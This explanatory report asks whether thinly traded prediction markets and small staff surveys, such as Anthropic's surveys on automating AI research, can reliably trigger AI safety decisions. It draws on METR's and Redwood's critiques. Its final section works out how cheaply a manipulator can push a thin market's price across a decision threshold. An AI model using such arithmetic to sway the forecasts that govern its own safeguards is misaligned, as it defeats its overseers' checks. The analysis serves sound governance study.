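# How much weight thinly traded forecasts can bear when they trigger AI safety decisions

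## What is a thinly traded forecast, and how can one trigger a decision?

A thinly traded forecast is a prediction-market price with few traders, little money or no recent trade behind it. It is one kind of sparse forecast, which is a probability that rests on very few people. Other sparse forecasts come from a panel of specialists or a survey of a dozen staff (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has polled employees about its models' research abilities). Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published rules for when they will add safeguards, hold back a release or stop training. The rules refer to dangerous abilities, and tests of the systems supply much of the evidence, but somebody still has to judge how soon a dangerous ability will arrive, or how likely it is to end in disaster. That judgment can come from a sparse forecast.

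### From a contract to a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening expects an average payout of 50 cents, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% sells, which pushes it down. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability, here 30%. They usually take the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask as the price, so a market can display a probability at which nobody has traded. An analysis of the real-money platforms Kalshi and Polymarket in the magazine Asterisk (2026) used this method.

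Economists have argued over what justifies this reading. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) imagines traders who stake their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced to them, with budgets unrelated to beliefs. When a contract trades at 75 cents, the opposite contract costs only 25 cents, so it takes three buyers to balance one seller. The price therefore shows only that three-quarters of the traders put the chance above 75%. Their average belief could be anywhere between about 56% and 94% (in general, between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*² for a price *p*). Manski's example was a real contract from October 2002 on the fall of Saddam Hussein by the following June. Commentators had quoted its price as the probability of war.

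*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) replied that few people bet everything they have on a small edge. If traders have log utility, under which an extra dollar matters less the richer a trader is, each bet grows in proportion to the gap between the trader's belief and the price, and the price equals the average belief exactly. With other plausible attitudes to risk and moderately spread beliefs, the price and the average belief typically differed by no more than a percentage point. The difference was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and one dollar.

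Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to have the stronger argument for ordinary questions in busy markets. But the average in their model is weighted by wealth, which matters a good deal when there are few traders. If two traders with $100 each put the chance of an event at 10%, and a third with $800 puts it at 60%, the price is 50 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 27%. The problem near zero matters too, because people tend to give catastrophes small probabilities. At a price of 5 cents, Manski's bounds run from 0.25% to 9.75%, which is a narrow range in percentage points but a nearly fortyfold difference as a ratio. Those bounds are a worst case, but both models also assume that no single trader can move the price, and that assumption fails in a thin market.

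Surveys and panels produce the same kind of number without trading. An organiser asks each person for a probability and combines the answers, often by taking the mean or the median. Expert elicitation is a structured version of this, with set procedures for choosing specialists, asking the questions and combining the answers. Manski thought direct questions might well be preferable to prices, because a survey can reach people who would never choose to trade and can show how far their answers differ, which a price cannot. The result can depend heavily on how the answers are combined. If eleven of twelve staff put a risk at 2% and the twelfth puts it at 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 7%. Surveys also usually don't reward people for being right. Manski's remedy was to pay respondents by a scoring rule, a formula under which honest and accurate probabilities earn the most. That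 works only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

### How a market can be thin

Thinness has at least three measures. The number of traders limits how many independent judgments the price can reflect. The money at stake affects how much anyone can earn by correcting a wrong price, and how much it costs to create one. The time since the last trade affects whether the price reflects recent news. Three invented markets show how a market can be thin by one measure but not by another.

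| Market | Traders | Money traded | Last trade | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | $2,000 | An hour ago | Little to gain from correcting an error |
| B | 4 | $500,000 | An hour ago | Four opinions at most |
| C | 900 | $300,000 | Six weeks ago | Price older than the latest news |

Market B would look healthy judged by volume, and it is the easiest of the three to misread. Asterisk raised the possibility that some high-volume markets on Kalshi and Polymarket are like this, with a few people wagering thousands of dollars each. Volumes vary widely. The median market on geopolitical and similar risks had $82,000 of trading, while the weekly COVID-19 questions that Kalshi launched in 2021 averaged about $8,000.

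A market's liquidity is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price far. It depends on the offers waiting at that moment, so a market that has had many traders can still be illiquid. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) lists stale prices and thin order books as flaws of current markets. In a thin order book, so few offers are outstanding that a handful of trades can shift the price substantially. Perhaps more worrying is how long such a shift can last. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of the play-money platform Manifold, cites an experiment there in which randomly placed trades, which carried no information, moved prices for weeks. The effect was larger in markets with fewer traders and less volume.

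Much the same checks apply to a survey or a panel: how many people answered, what they stood to gain or lose by their answers, and how old the answers are.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens.

Suppose a developer has five new AI models, and a forecaster gives each a 20% chance that outside testers will find a dangerous ability in it within a year. The testers find one in the first model and none in the other four. One in five is 20%, which matches the forecasts exactly. (This example only shows the arithmetic, since five forecasts are far too few to establish calibration in practice.) A second forecaster gave the first model 70% and the others 10% each.

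The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Model | Outcome | First forecaster | Squared gap | Second forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
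| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.026 |

On these five cases the second forecaster is, if anything, less well calibrated, since the event with a 70% forecast happened and the events with 10% forecasts never did. But only the second forecaster helps someone decide which model to hold back. On the first set of forecasts, a rule that blocks every model above 15% would block all five, and raising the threshold to 25% would release all five, so no threshold separates the dangerous model from the others. On the second set, any threshold between 10% and 70% blocks only the dangerous model.

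When Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient" to indicate how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities close to 0% or 100%. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster with no skill who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.) The constant 30% forecast matches the observed frequency but lacks what meteorologists call discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities on the occasions when the event then happens. A guide to forecast verification from the Centre for Australian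 Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of accuracy without value.

The Brier score is insensitive to errors among small probabilities, where AI risk estimates tend to fall. If an event happens once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says 1% overstates the risk tenfold but can expect a score less than 0.0001 worse than one who always says 0.1%. The score also doesn't reflect the consequences of different mistakes. When missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, CAWCR notes that deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified, even if this produces many false alarms, but that squared-error scores penalize this heavily.

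A single case proves little about whether forecasts are calibrated. Kalshi had a contract on whether German COVID-19 cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021. According to Asterisk, it was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed that number. Even if a forecaster is calibrated, about three in every hundred events they put at 3% will happen. But someone who has to act on a single forecast has no others to offset a miss like this.

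### Thresholds, crossings and risks

The published rules mentioned at the start are called frontier safety frameworks (or policies). A framework is a company's protocol for keeping the risks of its most advanced models at a level it considers acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company adds safeguards or stops, and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies adopted these documents voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that they have since influenced legislation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

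*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the underlying logic as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. Forecasts can enter such a commitment at three points.

Somebody must first choose X. Karnofsky looked for abilities that might emerge relatively soon and that carried, for example, a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. "Soon" and "nontrivial likelihood" are both forecasts, and Karnofsky acknowledged that companies were setting these thresholds by educated guesses. Setting a threshold also requires choosing how much risk to tolerate, which a forecast can't settle.

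Somebody must then judge whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Sometimes this is mostly a matter of measurement, but an expectation can also be enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. The company added that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would settle such questions. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) had found that ruling out its AI research threshold for the model Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

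Estimating the risk of harm is a further step, since a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody manages to misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the company evaluate how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place, and Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports assess the risk that remains after mitigation. These forecasts are the hardest to check, because there may never be an outcome that could confirm or refute a 1% estimate of catastrophe, whereas later tests can show that a judgment about a threshold crossing was wrong.

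### What a forecast is allowed to do

How good a forecast has to be depends on its role. Staff may use it only as information, with no rule tying any action to the number. A bad forecast can still mislead them, but they are free to discount it.

A forecast may instead be one input among several. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run, citing both Astra and a security incident.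 By 1 September the company had run more tests and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Expert judgment helped start this process, but test results were available alongside it from the first day, and more followed within a month.

A forecast's most demanding role is as the sole trigger for a decision, when nobody weighs it against anything else. For example, a developer could bind itself to stop training whenever the market probability of a serious AI-caused accident within a year exceeds 10%. Neither company's procedure works like this. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final determination, and at OpenAI, an advisory group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. Under the 10% rule, if the price is at 9% in a market like A in the table above, one person with a modest sum might push it over the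 threshold. In a market like C, the price may stay below the threshold for weeks after the danger has become clear.

Whether a sparse forecast deserves weight may therefore depend on the decision and on the forecast's role in it. A dozen specialists might be enough to inform the choice of a threshold but far too few to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The open questions are which roles suit such forecasts, given their track record, their biases and how easily someone can move them, and whether any of them is reliable enough to start or stop an action without other evidence.

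## Which AI safety decisions already rest on a few people's forecasts?

The clearest examples are Anthropic's decisions about whether its models can automate AI research. The company based one such decision in February 2026 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and another in April mainly on the judgment of a single officer. An EU code of practice calls for developers to forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk. No developer or law is known to have used a market price to trigger a safety decision.

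### A survey of 16 employees

AI that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that a company's methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for this, called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach once it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 security standard in place before a model reached the threshold, and it had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

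Automated tests can rule out such an ability, since a model that fails at routine research tasks can't replace a researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model, explained that most of these tests were no longer useful because the model did too well on them. One test was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental set of tools (190-fold with the standard set). Anthropic would have ruled the ability out if the model had scored below 0.6 on a suite of small research projects, but it scored 0.612. It did fall short on a few tests. For example, it solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems, below the pass mark of 22.5.

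The tests also depended on somebody's judgment. The 0.6 cut-off came from the person who designed the suite, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published the same month.

With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. (Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.) Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

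Eleven of the 16 people chose "unlikely", the lowest answer available, which was defined as a chance below 50%. Three thought a replacement was likely within the three months, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement in that time.

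Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. It said only that it would expect many positive answers, across most or all areas of its research, if a model had crossed the threshold. The follow-up conversations turned a divided result into a unanimous one, but they may not have changed the decision, because five positive answers out of 16 might not have met that standard anyway.

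The survey was meant to show that further safeguards were unnecessary, so the danger was false reassurance. In February, though, little depended on it, because Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6 under the ASL-3 standard and had chosen to write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, in line with what the policy would have required above the threshold. It wrote the report partly so that its compliance wouldn't depend on subjective assessments. It also called its case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross it.

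In the Risk Report, Anthropic put more weight on the same survey, using it as the main evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. It also argued that AI research was a good early proxy for other fields, and concluded from both claims that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

### METR's objections

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed this part of the Risk Report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had judged from that evidence alone.

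One of the main objections in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was that the answer options were too coarse, because "unlikely" covered everything from 0% to 50%. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 0.1%, but only the lower estimate fits a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

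METR also doubted that the respondents could judge such questions accurately. Its own trial of software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical when respondents who had not yet spent much time with a model guessed the most it could do with better tools.

It treated the small sample as a minor problem by comparison, which seems right. If Anthropic had collected 160 answers of "below 50%", it would have known more about how many employees held that view, but not whether they meant 40% or 0.1%.

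The survey's wording may have nudged respondents towards reassuring answers. They could tell what was at stake from the title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and from an opening statement that the survey was a main input to the decision. The most important question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated this problem as minor too, and asked for neutral wording in future.

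Anthropic followed up with only the five of 16 respondents whose answers implied a higher risk. METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that anyone had pressed these five hard, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without any pressure, rechecking only the higher-risk answers could move the result only towards lower risk. If a quarter of all respondents had misread the question, two or three of the 11 reassuring answers would probably have been mistakes too, but nobody checked those. Contacting all 16, or a random few from each group, would have avoided this problem with little extra work.

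One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". But Anthropic had written in the Risk Report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, counting a missing answer as a no. METR considered this a significant issue. It thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered.

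METR's remaining objections concerned what Anthropic inferred from the survey about entry-level researchers, and would have applied even if the survey had been conducted perfectly. Even if a model can't do everything a researcher does, it might run all the experiments and write all the code while people choose the direction, and that alone could speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic also hadn't argued explicitly for its assumption that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted to see evidence.

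Anthropic had other evidence, including a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It also gave METR further details in private, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR counted as meaningful evidence of lower risk. METR still needed outside evidence to call the risk very low, so it relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

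The evidence from public use shows that the employees' forecast was probably right, but nobody could have had it when deciding whether to release the model. METR began its review in early March and published it on 8 May, about three months after the release. By then, Anthropic had a considerably more capable model.

METR published two versions of its review, one of the Risk Report as it stood in late April and one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Those changes would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, which would remove the objection about the miscount but not the objections to the survey's design. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and had not asked for any redactions.

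### One officer's judgment

In April, Anthropic faced the same question about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking abilities. By then, a new version of the company's policy had changed the threshold. A model now crossed it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

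Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a survey of 18 people, again about an entry-level job. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had in February, but it didn't hold any this time.

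Before the follow-ups, five of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 already qualified or was likely to within three months. For Mythos Preview the comparable figure was five of 18, even though Anthropic described the new model's benchmark scores as a "striking leap". If the survey tracked ability closely, more people would probably have said yes. Staff may have raised their idea of what a researcher does as the models improved, or the samples may have been too small and too different to compare. Either way, it is hard to see how a survey whose results barely changed with this leap could show when a model was about to cross the threshold.

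Anthropic gave the survey a smaller role this time, describing the answers as consistent with its conclusion. The main reason it gave was that employees used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to being able to replace them, especially the more senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made this qualitative judgment based on talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that the grounds for such a judgment are "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

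To convey what the officer had seen, the company published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after twice asking for a fact-check. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky timing result. The examples make the judgment easier to understand, but they don't show how common such failures were relative to successes. An officer who talks to many colleagues may well know more than can be learned from 18 survey answers, but outsiders can scrutinise the survey more easily because they can count the answers and criticise the questions, as METR did.

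One measurement suggested the opposite. Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into a single index of ability and found that the index had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the timeline. The policy gave a doubling of the pace of progress as its example, so Anthropic had to explain why this result didn't count.

Anthropic argued that people, not AI, had caused the acceleration. It interviewed the employees behind the main advances and confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research was confidential, though outside reviewers received more detail. The judgment of a few people was therefore decisive again, this time about what had caused the acceleration rather than about a probability.

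Anthropic also investigated several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. Anthropic conceded that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. Nobody seems to have searched as hard for contributions that staff had underrated, which is much like the problem with the February follow-ups.

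Finally, Anthropic argued that any acceleration behind Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the acceleration revealed little about what Mythos Preview itself could do. This argument seems weak. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) calls it backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, we should expect a stronger model to speed it up more.

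### The fourfold productivity gain

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was mainly concerned with another number in the same document. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI, and the average answer was about four times. Anthropic argued that overall progress was still less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times larger than it observed.

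"Four times as productive" could mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its staff did everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, since people with AI take on many low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

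On the first reading, Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the speed-up was about 1.55 times. If it came to believe the fourfold figure, its median forecast for when AI could fully automate coding would drop from four years away to about 1.3.

A simple model shows what the disagreement means for Anthropic's threshold. Redwood assumes that if staff work *L* times as fast and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of *L*^0.55. Better research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so the overall pace is multiplied by ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓, or about 1.75 when *L* = 4. Redwood was unsure of the exponent and thought values from 0.3 to 0.7 were somewhat plausible. Those exponents give the following results.

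| Exponent | Pace of progress if staff work 1.55 times as fast | Pace of progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

If Redwood's guess of 1.55 is right, the pace stays far below a doubling whichever exponent one uses. If staff really do work four times as fast, the result depends on the exponent, and the model exceeds the threshold at the top of the range. So a determination that looks like a measurement can depend on how employees understood one survey question and on a parameter that nobody knows well.

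The two organisations also disagree about how far away a doubling is. Redwood's central estimate was that staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast, while Anthropic's statement implies about 40 times. Even with the lowest exponent in the table, the formula gives about 21 times. Redwood allowed that Anthropic might have meant something else by productivity, in which case the figure of 40 would not be comparable. Outsiders couldn't tell, because Anthropic hadn't published the survey question or how long people spent answering it.

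A later, larger poll produced the same number. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the median of 130 research staff put their output with Mythos Preview at roughly four times what it would be without AI. This makes it unlikely that the first figure came from a few enthusiasts, but it's still unclear what the figure means. "Output" seems closer to the weaker reading, and it can grow much faster than useful progress. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged code at eight times the daily rate of 2024.

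Redwood still regarded a careful survey of employees and managers as one of the best ways to measure the effect, especially for models that outsiders can't use. It preferred respondents who understand exactly what the question means over an unbiased sample, and ideally wanted a third party to run the survey. METR wanted more respondents. These recommendations conflict somewhat, but a company could follow both by polling widely and reporting the answers of the best-informed group separately.

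### Mythos 5 and the August Risk Report

Anthropic again concluded that the threshold for automated research did not apply to its next major model, Mythos 5. It relied partly on daily use before release, during which it systematically recorded where the model fell short of human researchers. It also relied on the index of ability, where the jump was similar to Mythos Preview's and showed no sign of compounding. METR's outside testing was consistent with the conclusion.

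By August Anthropic was also assessing an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August Risk Report, in which the company wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February.

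Anthropic had meanwhile developed a new test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes it as a set of problems that Anthropic's staff had once solved, in which the model has to find the root cause. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview already handled reliably. Model 2 found the cause in 62.8% of the remaining problems, Mythos Preview in 54.8% and Mythos 5 in 50.3%. Anthropic thought a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

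A test like this improves on asking people for their impressions because anyone with access can repeat it. But its 85% threshold is still a forecast about how well the test reflects ability to do the job, and models had already passed the thresholds on Anthropic's earlier tests without, in Anthropic's view, being able to do the job. The newer Mythos 5 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, which suggests that differences of a few points shouldn't count for much.

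For other fields, the August assessment relied on even fewer people. Mowshowitz notes that the 10% estimate for how much AI was speeding up robotics research came from a single interviewee. One person's estimate may be enough for a first look at a field where the risk seems remote, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about safeguards, since there is no second opinion to compare it with.

Mowshowitz doubted that any of these thresholds are literally binding. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect a leading developer to change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't technically crossed a threshold, the developer would probably act as though it had. If that's right, the staff surveys and tests inform a decision that executives make on wider grounds. This would limit the damage from one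 bad forecast but make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its policy.

### The EU's request for forecasts

Anthropic chose to survey its staff, but developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to producing forecasts. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the providers of the most capable models.

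Measure 1.1 of that chapter requires a company to write a framework that includes its risk tiers, defined largely by what a model can do, and the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The company may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with other providers.

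This differs from Anthropic's surveys in timing and purpose. The company makes the estimate before the model exists, so that it has time to prepare safeguards that may take many months to build. The safeguards apply when a model reaches the tier, and the measure does not oblige a company to pause or add a safeguard when a forecast passes a certain probability. In the terms used earlier, the forecast is information, or at most one input into planning.

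A bad forecast could still leave a company with a dangerous model and no adequate security, for example if it expects to reach the next tier in three years and gets there in one. Stating a range and its assumptions helps a regulator notice such a problem early, for instance when the company's expected date keeps moving closer. Forecasts made jointly with other providers would draw on more people than a survey within one company, but they might not be independent, because staff at competing developers read the same research and may share the same blind spots.

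The code doesn't set a minimum number of forecasters or require a record of past accuracy. A company could presumably satisfy the wording with the considered opinion of a few employees, if it explained their reasoning. The code's reference to aggregate forecasts also seems broad enough to cover prediction markets, but a market price would be only one of the things the company considered.

### Biology, other developers and market prices

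Small groups of experts also contribute to decisions about biological weapons risk. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists question the model about the steps in creating a dangerous pathogen. They generally found that it sped up research but did not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic combined their views with quantitative risk modelling and estimated that the model's help to an attacker stayed below the company's threshold.

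Besides the experts, Anthropic relied on a separate trial in which people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8, a threshold it had lowered from 4.5 after consulting experts. The change made the ability easier to rule out, but it made no difference here because 6.6 is above both thresholds. A future model with an average of three, however, would raise concern under the old threshold but not under the new one. A few specialists' advice could therefore matter more when they help choose the threshold than when they judge a particular model.

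OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not known to have based a threshold decision on a staff survey like Anthropic's, but they still rely on judgment in places, as OpenAI did with Astra. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined a high level of AI self-improvement as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and no single test can show whether a model has that effect. Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests with alert levels meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. To choose an alert level, somebody has to predict how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

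Market prices have no comparable role. Google and Anthropic have each run prediction markets among their employees, but there is no public sign that either has tied a safety decision to the prices.

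## How does a price form when few people trade?

When only a few people trade, the price depends heavily on the market's rules and on who traded last. Some markets only match traders with one another, and they may show no meaningful price if no two people want to trade at the same time. Others have an automated trader that always quotes a price. A single informed person can then correct the price, but anyone else with a modest sum can distort it, and it stays wrong until somebody notices and has a reason to fix it.

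### Why order books stall

Polymarket, like a stock exchange, uses an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy a contract on an AI accident is 8 cents and the best offer to sell is 20 cents, no trade happens until somebody accepts one of them, though the market may display the midpoint of 14 cents.

When there are few traders, people have good reasons not to post offers at all. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that an offer that waits a long time exposes its owner to the risk that news will make the price wrong. If a report of an accident comes out overnight, whoever reads it first buys at 20 cents from a seller who is still asleep. In a busy market the seller would have traded within minutes, so the risk is small.

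Trading against other people is also zero-sum, since one side gains only what the other loses. A careful trader should therefore wonder what the person accepting the offer knows. If everyone reasons this way, nobody trades, a result economists call the no-trade theorem. Informed traders still trade in large markets because they can profit from the many people who trade for fun or by mistake. A market among a dozen specialists may have no such people. In Hanson's extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. The informed person can't find anyone to bet against, so the price never reflects that person's knowledge.

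When few people trade, a poll might do better than a market. *Prediction Markets*, a laboratory study of settings with few traders, compared an order-book market with three alternatives. When the information was complex, the market did worse than an iterated poll, in which people give estimates over several rounds.

### An automated trader

Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule. The market always displays a probability, and anyone can replace it with their own. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one they replaced. A lone participant is in the same position as an expert paid for accuracy, and several participants are in effect trading with one another.

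In the logarithmic version, the score is *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, where *b* is a number that the operator chooses. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that this is equivalent to an automated market maker, a program that will buy or sell contracts at any time. If traders hold *y* YES contracts and *n* NO contracts, the program calculates

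C = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of a very small purchase of YES contracts is

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

When *y* and *n* are equal, the price is 50%. Buying YES contracts raises it, and buying NO contracts lowers it. The larger *b* is, the more contracts it takes to move the price by a given amount.

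Someone who trades only once and cares only about their average winnings does best by moving the price to what they believe. This doesn't hold for people who trade repeatedly. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) points out that a trader may first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

### What it costs to move the price

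Suppose that *b* is 100, each winning contract pays one unit of money, and the price is 10%. A manipulator who wants to raise it to 50% must, by the price formula, buy about 220 YES contracts for a total of 100 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 59 units. If the event happens, the contracts pay about 220 units and the manipulator gains about 161; otherwise the manipulator loses the 59.

If the true probability is 10%, the manipulator's expected loss is 0.9 × 59 − 0.1 × 161, or about 37 units. Someone who knows the true probability can buy 220 NO contracts and push the price back to 10%. This trader gains whatever the manipulator loses, and loses whatever the manipulator gains.

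| | Pays now | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Expected result at a true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator (10% to 50%) | 59 | +161 | −59 | −37 |
| Corrector (50% to 10%) | 161 | −161 | +59 | +37 |

The usual argument that markets resist manipulation is that traders can make money by correcting a wrong price. But the corrector has to put up 161 units, almost three times what the manipulator spent, and has a 10% chance of losing all of it, so a cautious person won't correct the price fully. If the corrector has log utility, the attitude to risk described earlier, and owns 200 units, they stop at a price of about 20%. With 1,000 units, they stop at about 12%.

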